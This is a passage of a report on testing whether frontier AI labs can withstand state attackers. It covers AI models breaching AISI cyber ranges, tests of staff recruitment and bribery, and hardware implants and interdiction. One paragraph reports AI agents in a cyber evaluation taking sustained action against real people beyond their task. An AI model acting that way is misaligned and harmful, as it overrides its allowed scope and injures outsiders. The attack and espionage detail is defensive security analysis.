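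Testers can only partly reproduce physical attacks. CBEST may exclude them, while TIBER-EU allows testers to enter a building and plant a device if the bank formally consents and the testers stay within the law.

Three years is also a long gap between tests for a frontier lab. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median time between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a lab would release about 22 models between tests, and some of those releases would probably bring new data centres or partners with access. RAND recommends ongoing penetration tests from SL3 upwards. That fits a lab better, and a full exercise could perhaps be added every year.

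### AI models as attackers

A lab could use AI models to do some of the hacking its testers don't have time for. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice.

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps. The model averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, and the next best model averaged 16. A newer version did better the following month, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and also solved Cooling Tower, a range built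 around industrial control systems.

These ranges were easy targets because they had no active defenders and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
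|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

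Mathur reports the run counts for Zero Energy in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with separate zones for office work, administration and research. The models had to obtain a scrambled form of the research zone's main administrator password, which would give them control of that zone's Windows machines. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI planted no route through these defences, so the models had to find one. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

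GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, enough to pay a human tester for 34 minutes at $300 an hour. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest run. If models can do this on real networks, a lab could afford far more attempts than any human team would make in 12 weeks. But many runs of one model are less useful than the same number of attempts by different people, because the model may overlook the same things each time.

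The results have serious limits as a guide to attacks on a lab. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the experiment. Zero Energy had no human security team, no real users and no cloud services. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as internal and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. AISI plans a new version with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

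Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

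Irregular, a testing firm that works for several labs, has tried the models on real systems, though not on a live company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which Irregular wrote after an evaluation with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed 62 per cent of the challenges.

Models are also good at finding software flaws, which would help a tester who has a lab's code. R&D World reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with it, 400 of them high-severity or critical. About 50 organisations with early access received reports of more than 10,000 serious zero-days. A lab could search its own software the same way and might find some of the flaws that otherwise only a state would know about.

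Running such a model on a lab's live network would carry its own risks. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, beyond their task, during a cyber evaluation. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its work. A human tester knows that going beyond the agreed scope may be a crime, but an AI agent may do so anyway. Testers who used a competitor's model on the competitor's servers would also send that competitor a description of the lab's weaknesses.

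### What a simulated network leaves out

Even an AI model that completed every cyber range would reproduce only part of a state's attack. Its success would show that an attacker already on the network could reach the target, but a state's main advantage over a private tester is often in getting onto the network or in obtaining the weights without network access.

Zero Energy had no employees to befriend, no office to enter and no suppliers whose software updates an attacker might already control. A model's success there therefore doesn't show whether a lab's technician would take a bribe, or whether someone tampered with a server during shipping.

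Skill at finding software flaws doesn't fill this gap either, because some of a state's best routes don't depend on flaws. An administrator can copy the weights onto a drive without exploiting a bug, so fixing all 400 serious bugs in a report like Cloudflare's wouldn't make that any harder. Upstream access, meaning access through a company the lab depends on, may also take years to build, and a tester with a better model still needs the supplier's permission to look for it.

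AI attackers are therefore most useful for remote intrusion, which covers 20 of RAND's 38 techniques. There, they could considerably narrow the gap in hours between a commercial team and an OC4 unit. For the other 18, a lab still needs people, physical inspections and cooperation from its suppliers.

### How much a clean result is worth

The following example, in which all figures are invented, shows why it helps to strengthen a tester. Suppose that, before any test, a lab has a 90 per cent chance of being breached by an OC5 attacker. Among 1,000 such labs, the attacker would breach 900 and fail to breach 100. Suppose also that a tester never breaches any of those 100.

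Suppose 900 of 1,000 labs are vulnerable to the real attacker, and a weaker tester can break into 40 per cent of those, or 360. The tester finds nothing at the other 540 vulnerable labs or at the 100 sound ones, so 640 labs receive a clean result. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a lab is vulnerable only from 90 per cent to about 84 per cent.

A strong tester breaks into 95 per cent of the vulnerable labs and misses only 45. As a result, 145 labs receive a clean result, and 45 of those, about 31 per cent, are vulnerable. The strength of a clean result as evidence of security therefore depends heavily on the tester's skill.

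Hiring the weak tester repeatedly is a poor substitute. Six independent clean tests would bring the probability down to about 30 per cent, but tests by similar teams aren't independent. A team that can't get a zero-day this year probably won't get one next year either.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Somebody who gave the lab only a 50 per cent chance of being vulnerable would end up at 37.5 per cent after the weak test and about 5 per cent after the strong one. A high starting estimate seems reasonable for OC5, since RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. Nobody can measure a tester's real success rate against OC5-vulnerable labs, because nobody knows which labs those are. The lab could plant weaknesses and count how many its testers find, but that would measure only their skill at finding the kinds of weakness it thought to plant.

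### Does granted access make a test unrealistic?

If testers start with an engineer's account, the lab can object that a successful theft proves only that someone who already has that access can steal. Its outer defences might have stopped a real attacker from getting that far. An attacker who did get through might also have alerted the security team on the way in, whereas the testers start undetected.

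Testers given generous help can break into a lab that would have withstood a real attack, and these false alarms also make clean results weaker evidence of security. In the invented example, suppose the extra help lets the strong tester also break into half of the 100 sound labs. Clean results then go to 45 vulnerable labs and only 50 sound ones, and the chance that a lab with a clean result is vulnerable rises from 31 to 47 per cent.

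Supporters of the method reply that it tests the inner defences directly, while an outside test may barely reach them. In another invented case, an outside team gets in on two attempts out of ten and then reaches the weights half the time. The lab sees one theft in ten attempts and may feel fairly safe, but a state that gets in nine times out of ten and faces the same inner defences would steal the weights 45 per cent of the time. Ten tests that all began inside the network would have examined those defences ten times instead of twice.

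The foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating highly privileged insiders because this tests the controls inside a network, where defences may be weaker than at the perimeter. AI labs may have the same weakness, but there is no public evidence either way.

The reply is the stronger argument for judging a lab against OC4 or OC5. We can expect attackers of those classes to get a foothold somewhere, so the useful question is what happens afterwards. But the leg-up must not take testers past the defence the lab is relying on. If a lab keeps its weights on machines connected to no other network, testers who start with an account on one of those machines have skipped the main obstacle, and their success means little. Starting them with an account on the office network would leave that obstacle in place.

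Zero Energy's faulty router gave the models an unintended leg-up by letting them bypass the outer machines. Their 23 successful runs are therefore no evidence about that layer, but they are still good evidence about the inner network, where the models had no login credentials and had to work out for themselves how to get the administrator's password.

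## Testing whether staff can be recruited or coerced

A foreign intelligence service can get an administrator's password by recruiting the administrator instead of hacking. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence threats to research secrets as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. A lab therefore has reason to test its staff as well as its servers. But a test can harm even an employee who passes it, and the law forbids some of the methods a real recruiter would use.

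### How a service recruits an insider

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's 2013 article in a CIA journal, lists six stages of recruitment. The last column below is a rough guide to how far a test of a lab could follow each one.

| Stage | What the service does | What a test may imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Looks for people with access to what it wants | All of it, using public sources |
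| Assessing | Studies a candidate's access, needs and grievances | Access and public work history, but not debts, health or love affairs |
| Developing | Builds a relationship | Brief professional contact under a false name |
| Recruiting | Asks the person to spy | A scripted offer, under strict conditions |
| Handling | Trains the agent and sets tasks | All of it, with a volunteer as the agent |
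| Handover or ending | Passes the agent to a new officer or breaks off contact | Little of use to the lab |

CIA officers traditionally learn four motives for spying: money, ideology, compromise (blackmail) and ego. Burkett thinks this list is too simple, and his main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames wanted to avoid bankruptcy and planned to sell information only once, for $50,000. The KGB's counterintelligence chief there paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB could protect him only if it knew who might expose him, and Ames wrote out a list of names. Ames went on spying for nine years and earned an estimated $2.7 million. A tester who makes an offer and records the answer would miss most of this, because Ames approached the KGB himself and gave up far more once he trusted his handler.

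Recruiters now do much of their early work online. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes security services (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), describes how Chinese military intelligence advertises jobs for policy and defence analysts. According to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*, the recruiters rank applicants by their likely access, interview them by video and ask for a trial report. They tell successful candidates that the client wants more privileged material, and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. China's foreign ministry called the allegation fabricated.

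The bulletin mainly concerns people with government or military connections, but the method doesn't depend on those connections. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative reporters, says two consultancies approached its staff after it published an investigation into China's repression of critics abroad. The UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* reported that fake profiles and similar approaches had targeted more than 10,000 UK nationals in a year. A tester could copy every step up to the request for privileged material, since until then the recruiter has only offered someone work.

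### Ding and Williams

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an insider was at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding stole more than 2,000 pages and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

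By early 2023 Ding was setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and telling investors that he could copy and modify Google's technology. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it seem that he was at the office, according to prosecutors quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, portrays a man who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. The Justice Department's summary of the evidence mentions no intelligence officer, but it says Ding meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

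In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that, when he took the files, Ding knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for Google's losses (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

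The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

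Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence company L3Harris, sold his employer's trade secrets to the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft. A court sentenced him to 87 months, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

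Neither man needed to break into anything, and neither case, as reported, involved blackmail. A lab cannot learn from two prosecutions how common each motive is, because they leave out insiders who were never caught. But Ding's case suggests testing whether a lab notices confidential files moving to a personal account month after month, since that is how he took them from Google. A fake recruiter who contacted him in 2022 might have learned that he would discuss a senior job elsewhere, but many loyal engineers would do the same.

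### From phishing to threats

Simulated phishing is the mildest available test. The lab sends staff a deceptive email and records who clicks, who types in a password and who reports it. The lab can usually give notice in a staff policy instead of getting each person's consent. Most harm comes from the choice of bait. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff a test email promising a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after they objected.

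In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training after clicking failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who received none. The content of the email mattered much more. About 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update an email password, while 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A lab could therefore raise or lower its score substantially by choosing a different email.

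*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training pages shown to people who clicked did not make them more careful, and may have made them less so. Staff also had a button for reporting suspicious emails, which they used throughout the study, and quickly enough for the company to spot new campaigns. For a lab, the time until the first report is probably a more useful result than the share of staff who click, because a state needs only one click and can keep sending emails. Neither figure measures loyalty, since people who click do so by mistake rather than to help an attacker.

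Fake recruitment approaches are more realistic tests. A tester poses as a consultancy, offers paid work and sees whether the employee reports the contact or volunteers confidential details. The lab should tell all staff in advance that it may run such tests, without saying when, and the tester should stop before asking for secrets. The main danger is that the lab learns who wants to leave, which the tester can prevent by giving managers only totals and withholding names. A tester should also avoid posing as a journalist, a regulator or a campaigner for AI safety. The recruiter in RAND's hypothetical scenario claims to have a plan to slow AI down, but copying this approach would teach worried employees to distrust outsiders they may have a legal right to talk to.

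A staged recruitment attempt shows how many employees report a suspicious offer and how much they tell a stranger, but not who would spy. The tester ends contact before the employee has to make that decision.

Burkett cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. Among spies active in the first 32 years, 47 per cent said they did it for money, and the share rose to 74 per cent among those exposed in the 1980s. The figures cover only spies who were caught and rely on their own accounts of their motives, but they make bribery an obvious thing to test. Anyone approached should have agreed beforehand to tests that include offers. The lab also needs a written rule for what happens to anyone who accepts, because that person could lose their career over a simulated offer.

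A lab would learn little about whether its staff can be bribed by making them test offers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 employees have useful access and each has a one-in-500 chance of being willing to accept a foreign service's bribe. If the lab makes offers to 100 of them at random, it has only an 18 per cent chance of reaching anybody who would accept. A state that can approach all 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. Someone who turns down a tester's $5,000 might also accept $1 million, which is a tenth of an OC4 budget. Test offers are better for checking whether staff report approaches, since the lab can count how many of the 100 told its security team and how long they took.

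Imitating threats or blackmail is the harshest test and the hardest to justify. For the test to be realistic, the tester would have to find something the employee is ashamed of, or threaten a relative, and the employee would have to believe the threat. An employee who had fully consented would know it was false, while one who didn't know could be terrified, confess something private to a spouse or attack the tester. The lab would learn only how one person reacted to one threat. According to Burkett, CIA training actively discourages coercion because coerced agents are often resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. Other services may be more willing to use it, but a lab has little reason to put its staff through a method that produces worse agents than voluntary recruitment does.

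### What the law allows

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private US employers from requiring, requesting or even suggesting a lie-detector test. An employer investigating a particular theft may, under strict conditions, ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take one. Staff cannot sign these rights away in an employment contract. If a lab hires a company to do background checks, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lab to tell the person in a separate document and get their written permission. The lab must give the person a copy of the report before acting against them because of it.

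Federal law allows testers to record conversations they take part in. California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to the recording. A fake recruiter who secretly records a call with an engineer in San Francisco may therefore commit a crime, even if the engineer's employer approved the call.

Threatening employees is legally riskier. It is a federal crime to send a message across state lines that threatens someone's reputation, with intent to extort money or anything else of value. A tester could argue that he never meant to keep what he demanded, but the lab would depend on a prosecutor or jury believing him. The threatened employee could also sue.

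A lab should choose which staff to test by what they can access. Testing only Chinese-born staff in response to the Ding case could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to treat people differently because of their national origin. Title VII makes an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance, but most jobs at AI labs do not. Immigration law adds some protection against discrimination by citizenship. Selecting staff by birthplace would also make for a poor test, because Americans spy for foreign governments too. Ames spied for Moscow, and the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst Ana Montes spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while living only on her government salary.

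In the EU and Britain, data-protection law covers the notes a tester keeps about an employee. European regulators doubt that staff can freely consent to their employer's use of their data, because they may lose their jobs if they refuse. A lab would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in security, show that the test is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks beforehand. Information about health, sexuality or political opinions has extra protection, which rules out collecting most of what a blackmailer would look for. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights gave weight to whether an employer had warned its employee about monitoring. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that monitor staff. A British employee who loses trust in an employer after a cruel test may be able to resign and claim constructive dismissal.

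A government can go further. The American polygraph law exempts government employers, and lets the federal government test employees of some defence and intelligence contractors. Undercover officers can also make offers that no private tester would dare to. In 2009 an FBI officer posing as an Israeli spy approached Stewart Nozette, an American scientist whom the FBI was already investigating. Nozette sold the officer classified information and later received a 13-year prison sentence.

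Prosecutors cannot always use what such an operation finds. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that they must prove the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. That would be difficult with an engineer picked at random. English law has no defence of entrapment, but since *R v Looseley* (2001) a court can stop a prosecution if agents of the state lured someone into a crime. The American defence covers only inducement by the government, so it does not apply to a lab's own tester. It also protects people only from conviction, so they could still lose their jobs. If an agency and a lab tested staff together, they would have to agree beforehand whether accepting a bribe leads to a warning, dismissal or arrest, and tell staff what they had decided.

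### Whether polygraphs and vetting find spies

An employer would not need to make false offers if it could identify likely spies another way, such as with a polygraph. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, an American scientific body, concluded that polygraphs can detect lies about a specific event better than chance but are not accurate enough to screen employees. It gave a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a polygraph test more accurate than most of the evidence supports. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees also fail. Reducing that number to about 40 means that eight of the ten spies pass.

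At the first setting, an employee who failed would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. A lab could hardly dismiss 1,600 people on that evidence, and investigating them all would take years. Ames passed two polygraphs while he was spying. Some agencies value the test because people confess during it, or because it may deter spying. Those effects are plausible, but they depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and they don't show that it can tell spies from anyone else.

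Background checks have the same difficulty with rare events, since many people have debts or relatives abroad and almost none of them spy. Their accuracy is also harder to measure, because an agency never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have become spies, and it doesn't know how many spies it has accepted. Ames and Montes both worked in jobs that required clearances, and Montes kept winning promotions. A check when Google hired Ding in 2019 could not have found a job offer from 2022, so a lab that relies on vetting has to repeat it.

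Vetting still seems worthwhile for the few people who can reach the weights. It can expose a false CV or an undeclared foreign employer, and it makes it harder for an attacker to plant a candidate in a job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include vetting to government standards among the measures for their two highest levels of protection. Nevo thinks proper screening may need exceptions to employment law, for which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent. NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum, provides for government help with vetting. But a lab that has vetted everyone should still assume that a capable intelligence service could recruit somebody.

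### Testing what a recruited insider could do

If recruitment is likely to succeed somewhere, a lab can run a test that assumes it already has. Instead of tempting unsuspecting staff, the lab asks for volunteers to act as recruited insiders, and a tester plays their foreign handler. A volunteer would know details that an outside tester with insider credentials wouldn't, such as which colleague approves requests without reading them.

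The lab might choose a researcher, a system administrator and a data-centre technician as volunteers, because each has different access. They keep their normal accounts and duties. Only the volunteers, the testers and a small control group know about the exercise, and each volunteer carries a letter to show if security staff confront them. The volunteers try to take harmless marker files instead of real weights.

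The handler then sets increasingly suspicious tasks. The volunteer might begin by opening documents from another team's project, then upload some to a personal cloud account, as Ding did. Next, a colleague who is also taking part in the test could use the volunteer's badge while the volunteer is away. Finally, the volunteer tries to copy the marker file stored beside the weights, which may require persuading a second employee to approve the transfer. The volunteer is allowed to give that employee a plausible excuse, but not to bribe or threaten anyone.

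At each step the control group records whether the attempt worked, when the first alert appeared and when somebody acted on it. It also records whether colleagues reported the volunteer and how long the report took to reach someone who could suspend the account. These delays matter because a theft can be finished in an afternoon, before anyone reads the alert.

The same volunteers can test the channel for reporting an approach. One tells the security team that a consultancy has offered money for information about training methods. Another says that a stranger has threatened to reveal an affair. Without frightening anyone, the lab can measure how soon somebody responds and whether they offer protection or begin disciplinary proceedings. Burkett notes that blackmail most often works on people who have made a mistake and believe they need a foreign service's help to avoid punishment. An employee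 who expects to be fired for admitting to an affair is therefore easier to blackmail.

The results can guide spending even if nobody knows how many employees would betray the lab. Suppose a state recruits two people, and each has a 50 per cent chance of getting the weights out. If their attempts are independent, the state has a 75 per cent chance of success. Better controls that cut each person's chance to 5 per cent would cut the state's chance to just under 10 per cent, even with the same two recruits.

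If every volunteer fails, the result still needs some caution, because volunteers are few. With 20 volunteers, the true success rate for similar people could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Volunteers also know that they will not go to prison, so they may take risks that a spy would avoid and trip alarms sooner. A real spy could also wait two years for a promotion that brings better access.

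The exercise measures almost none of the staff's susceptibility to recruitment or coercion. It cannot show how many employees would take a bribe, act from conviction, give in to a threat or slowly come to trust a handler as Ames did. It also cannot show whether the people with the most access are the easiest to recruit, which would make the lab much more vulnerable than the average employee's susceptibility would indicate.

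It also works less well for research secrets than for weights, because no software can log what somebody remembers. A lab could ask volunteers to write down everything they know about projects other than their own, and have those teams check the answers. This would show how well the lab keeps its projects separate, and so how much a single recruit could reveal.

### Whether advance consent would permit harsher tests

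A lab could ask everyone with access to the weights to agree in advance to harsher tests without knowing when they would happen. Supporters can point out that other professions accept similar treatment, such as US military aircrew, who go through mock capture and interrogation because they may face the real thing. Staff at a frontier lab may also face real recruiters, and practice could help them recognise one. The group would be small and well paid, and many members could find work elsewhere. General consent would also preserve some of the surprise that would be lost if staff had to agree to each test.

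Opponents reply that consent means little when people must give it to get a job they want. An employee who signed in January also could not know how a false blackmail threat would feel in October, perhaps during a divorce. Consent would not cover a spouse who opened the letter, or override laws that employees cannot waive, such as the polygraph act. A further objection, about security, is that once staff know threats may be drills, someone who receives a real one may assume it is a test and ignore it, or play along to see what happens.

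Supporters have the better case for tests that use false recruiters and small offers of money. Advance consent removes much of the unfairness, and a lab can limit the remaining harm by withholding participants' names from managers and letting people leave the programme without penalty. A drill can also train staff to report suspicious job offers, which they should do whether or not the offer is part of the drill.

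Opponents of testing staff with simulated threats are right. A blackmail test is convincing only if the employee doesn't know it is a test, whereas aircrew in a training exercise know when it begins and that instructors are watching. The lab would risk serious harm to learn how one employee reacts to one threat, when a volunteer following a script could show whether the security team responds to a call reporting a threat.

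## Testing for tampered hardware and intercepted shipments

A foreign intelligence service doesn't need to recruit a data-centre technician if the lab installs a server that the service has already altered. An implant is hardware or firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a device) that someone secretly adds to give an attacker access. Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer in order to alter it. To look for implants, a lab needs different tools from a hacker's, including X-ray machines, microscopes and spare servers it can destroy.

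### From chip design to data centre

Several companies handle an AI server before a lab switches it on, and an attacker could work through any of them.

| Stage | Who handles the equipment | What an attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The chip company and its software suppliers | The circuit plans, and so every chip made from them |
| Chip manufacture | A specialised factory, called a foundry | The plans, after the designer's last check |
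| Assembly | Board factories and the server maker | Components on the board, or firmware |
| Transit and storage | Freight brokers, carriers, warehouses and customs | Anything within reach once the case is open |
| Installation and repair | The data-centre operator and its contractors | Firmware, cables and spare parts |

A change made early in the supply chain reaches many machines and is hard to find, because it is inside the chip and every copy has it. But the attacker can't easily choose which customers receive those chips. An attacker who intercepts shipments can target one lab, but has to alter each machine separately.

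A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the design files could make such a change without help from the rest of the foundry. They could swap some of the chip's standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that engineers combine into larger ones. The researchers simulated a simple processor, but did not manufacture it, and found that two swaps were enough to make it treat every program as fully trusted.

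Designers can arrange a chip to leave less room for Trojans, but this may not keep out a skilled attacker. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, defended chip layouts for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

At the assembly stage, the chips that manage a server deserve as much attention as the expensive ones that run the models. Eclypsium, a security company in Oregon, showed that an attacker with access to one of these management chips could change a model's weights in the server's memory in less than a minute. According to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack worked over a network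 and only with certain protections switched off. Nvidia, which made the system, replied that strong memory protections block it. Someone who altered the same chip in a factory might gain similar control without using the network.

Recent thefts show how exposed hardware is in transit. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites an NBC report that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment on the road since June 2026. They broke into freight brokers' accounts to read shipping schedules, impersonated carriers and, in one case, apparently broadcast a false location for a trailer. These gangs wanted to sell the equipment, but an intelligence service with the same access could alter a server and send it on to the buyer.

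### The NSA's intercepted shipments

The established case of interdiction is American. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter article by the head of the agency's Access and Target Development branch, describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency, then repackaged the devices and put them back in transit. The article describes these operations as among the NSA hacking unit's most productive. In one case, a beacon first made contact after several months, and the agency used it to explore the network around the device.

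Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) reported that the journalist Glenn Greenwald made the document public in May 2014. It came from the files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A photograph showed a box with the logo of Cisco, the American network-equipment maker. Cisco had not agreed to the tampering, and Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* (2014) describes its protest.

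A lab that watched a new server's traffic for four weeks before accepting it would have missed this beacon, which stayed silent for months. However, the evidence is old and concerns network devices rather than AI servers. It also comes from an official praising their own unit to colleagues, and it doesn't include how many targets found the implants.

### The disputed Supermicro report

According to SecurityWeek, Bloomberg claimed in October 2018 that the Chinese government had planted tiny chips on motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker, to spy on more than 30 American organisations, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 sources and alleged that Chinese agents had bribed or pressured factory managers.

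Apple and Amazon issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported them, and the British agency said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' assessments, according to ITPro's *US DHS and UK's NCSC defend Apple and Amazon's denial*. Supermicro hired the investigators Nardello & Co., who tested current production boards and versions sold to Apple and Amazon. MacRumors (2018) reported that they also examined software and design files and found no unauthorised components or signals. That December, Fortune (2018) noted that no other news outlet or security researcher had confirmed the story.

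Bloomberg published a second report in February 2021, which described the events in its first report as part of a longer chain. Fortune (2021) thought the second report raised more questions than it answered. Supermicro (2021) rejected this report too, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the newly alleged incident had happened.

The Nardello audit covered only a sample of boards, so it doesn't disprove Bloomberg's claim that some had an extra chip. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and the named companies and agencies that should have known about it denied it, so it shouldn't be treated as a second documented case alongside the NSA's. A suspect motherboard for independent laboratories to examine would be far better evidence than another anonymous source.

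### Inspecting a server without destroying it

The simplest inspection is to compare a new server with a trusted reference unit, often called a golden sample. Inspectors photograph both boards, check the components against the maker's parts list, and measure power use and electrical signals. A lab could do much of this with cameras and ordinary electronics equipment, but it needs the maker's documents to know which components belong on the board.

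The comparison fails if the reference contains the same implant, as it would if someone had altered the chip's design. Makers also substitute parts between batches, which causes false alarms. Electrical tests are cheap, but Dorschel and colleagues warn that they can miss a Trojan that stays inactive until a rare event triggers it.

Inspectors must also make sure they have the right server. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three people connected with Supermicro of smuggling servers to China. *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes camera footage of workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies, allegedly to fool inspectors. One defendant, Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors have not charged the company.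 A lab that picks servers for inspection by their stickers could be fooled the same way. A secret key built into each chip at the factory is better proof of identity, and the draft SL5 standard requires one for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models.

X-rays let inspectors see inside a closed case or a chip's package without damaging it. They can reveal an added component or unexpected wiring, but not altered firmware. Electronics manufacturers and specialist laboratories have X-ray machines suitable for boards. Researchers have so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, to see the fine structure of a chip. Infrared imaging is easier to arrange but shows less detail.

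Firmware measurement is cheap enough for a lab to use on every server. At start-up, a security chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware, a number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a secret key. The lab then checks the fingerprint against a list of correct values from the maker. Besides that list, the lab needs only hardware that supports the method.

This check detects firmware that was replaced in a warehouse. It misses an added component that doesn't change the firmware, malicious firmware that an attacker inserted into the maker's official release, and changes to memory after start-up, like those Eclypsium made. If the attacker altered the security chip itself, the chip could report the correct fingerprint whatever the server was running.

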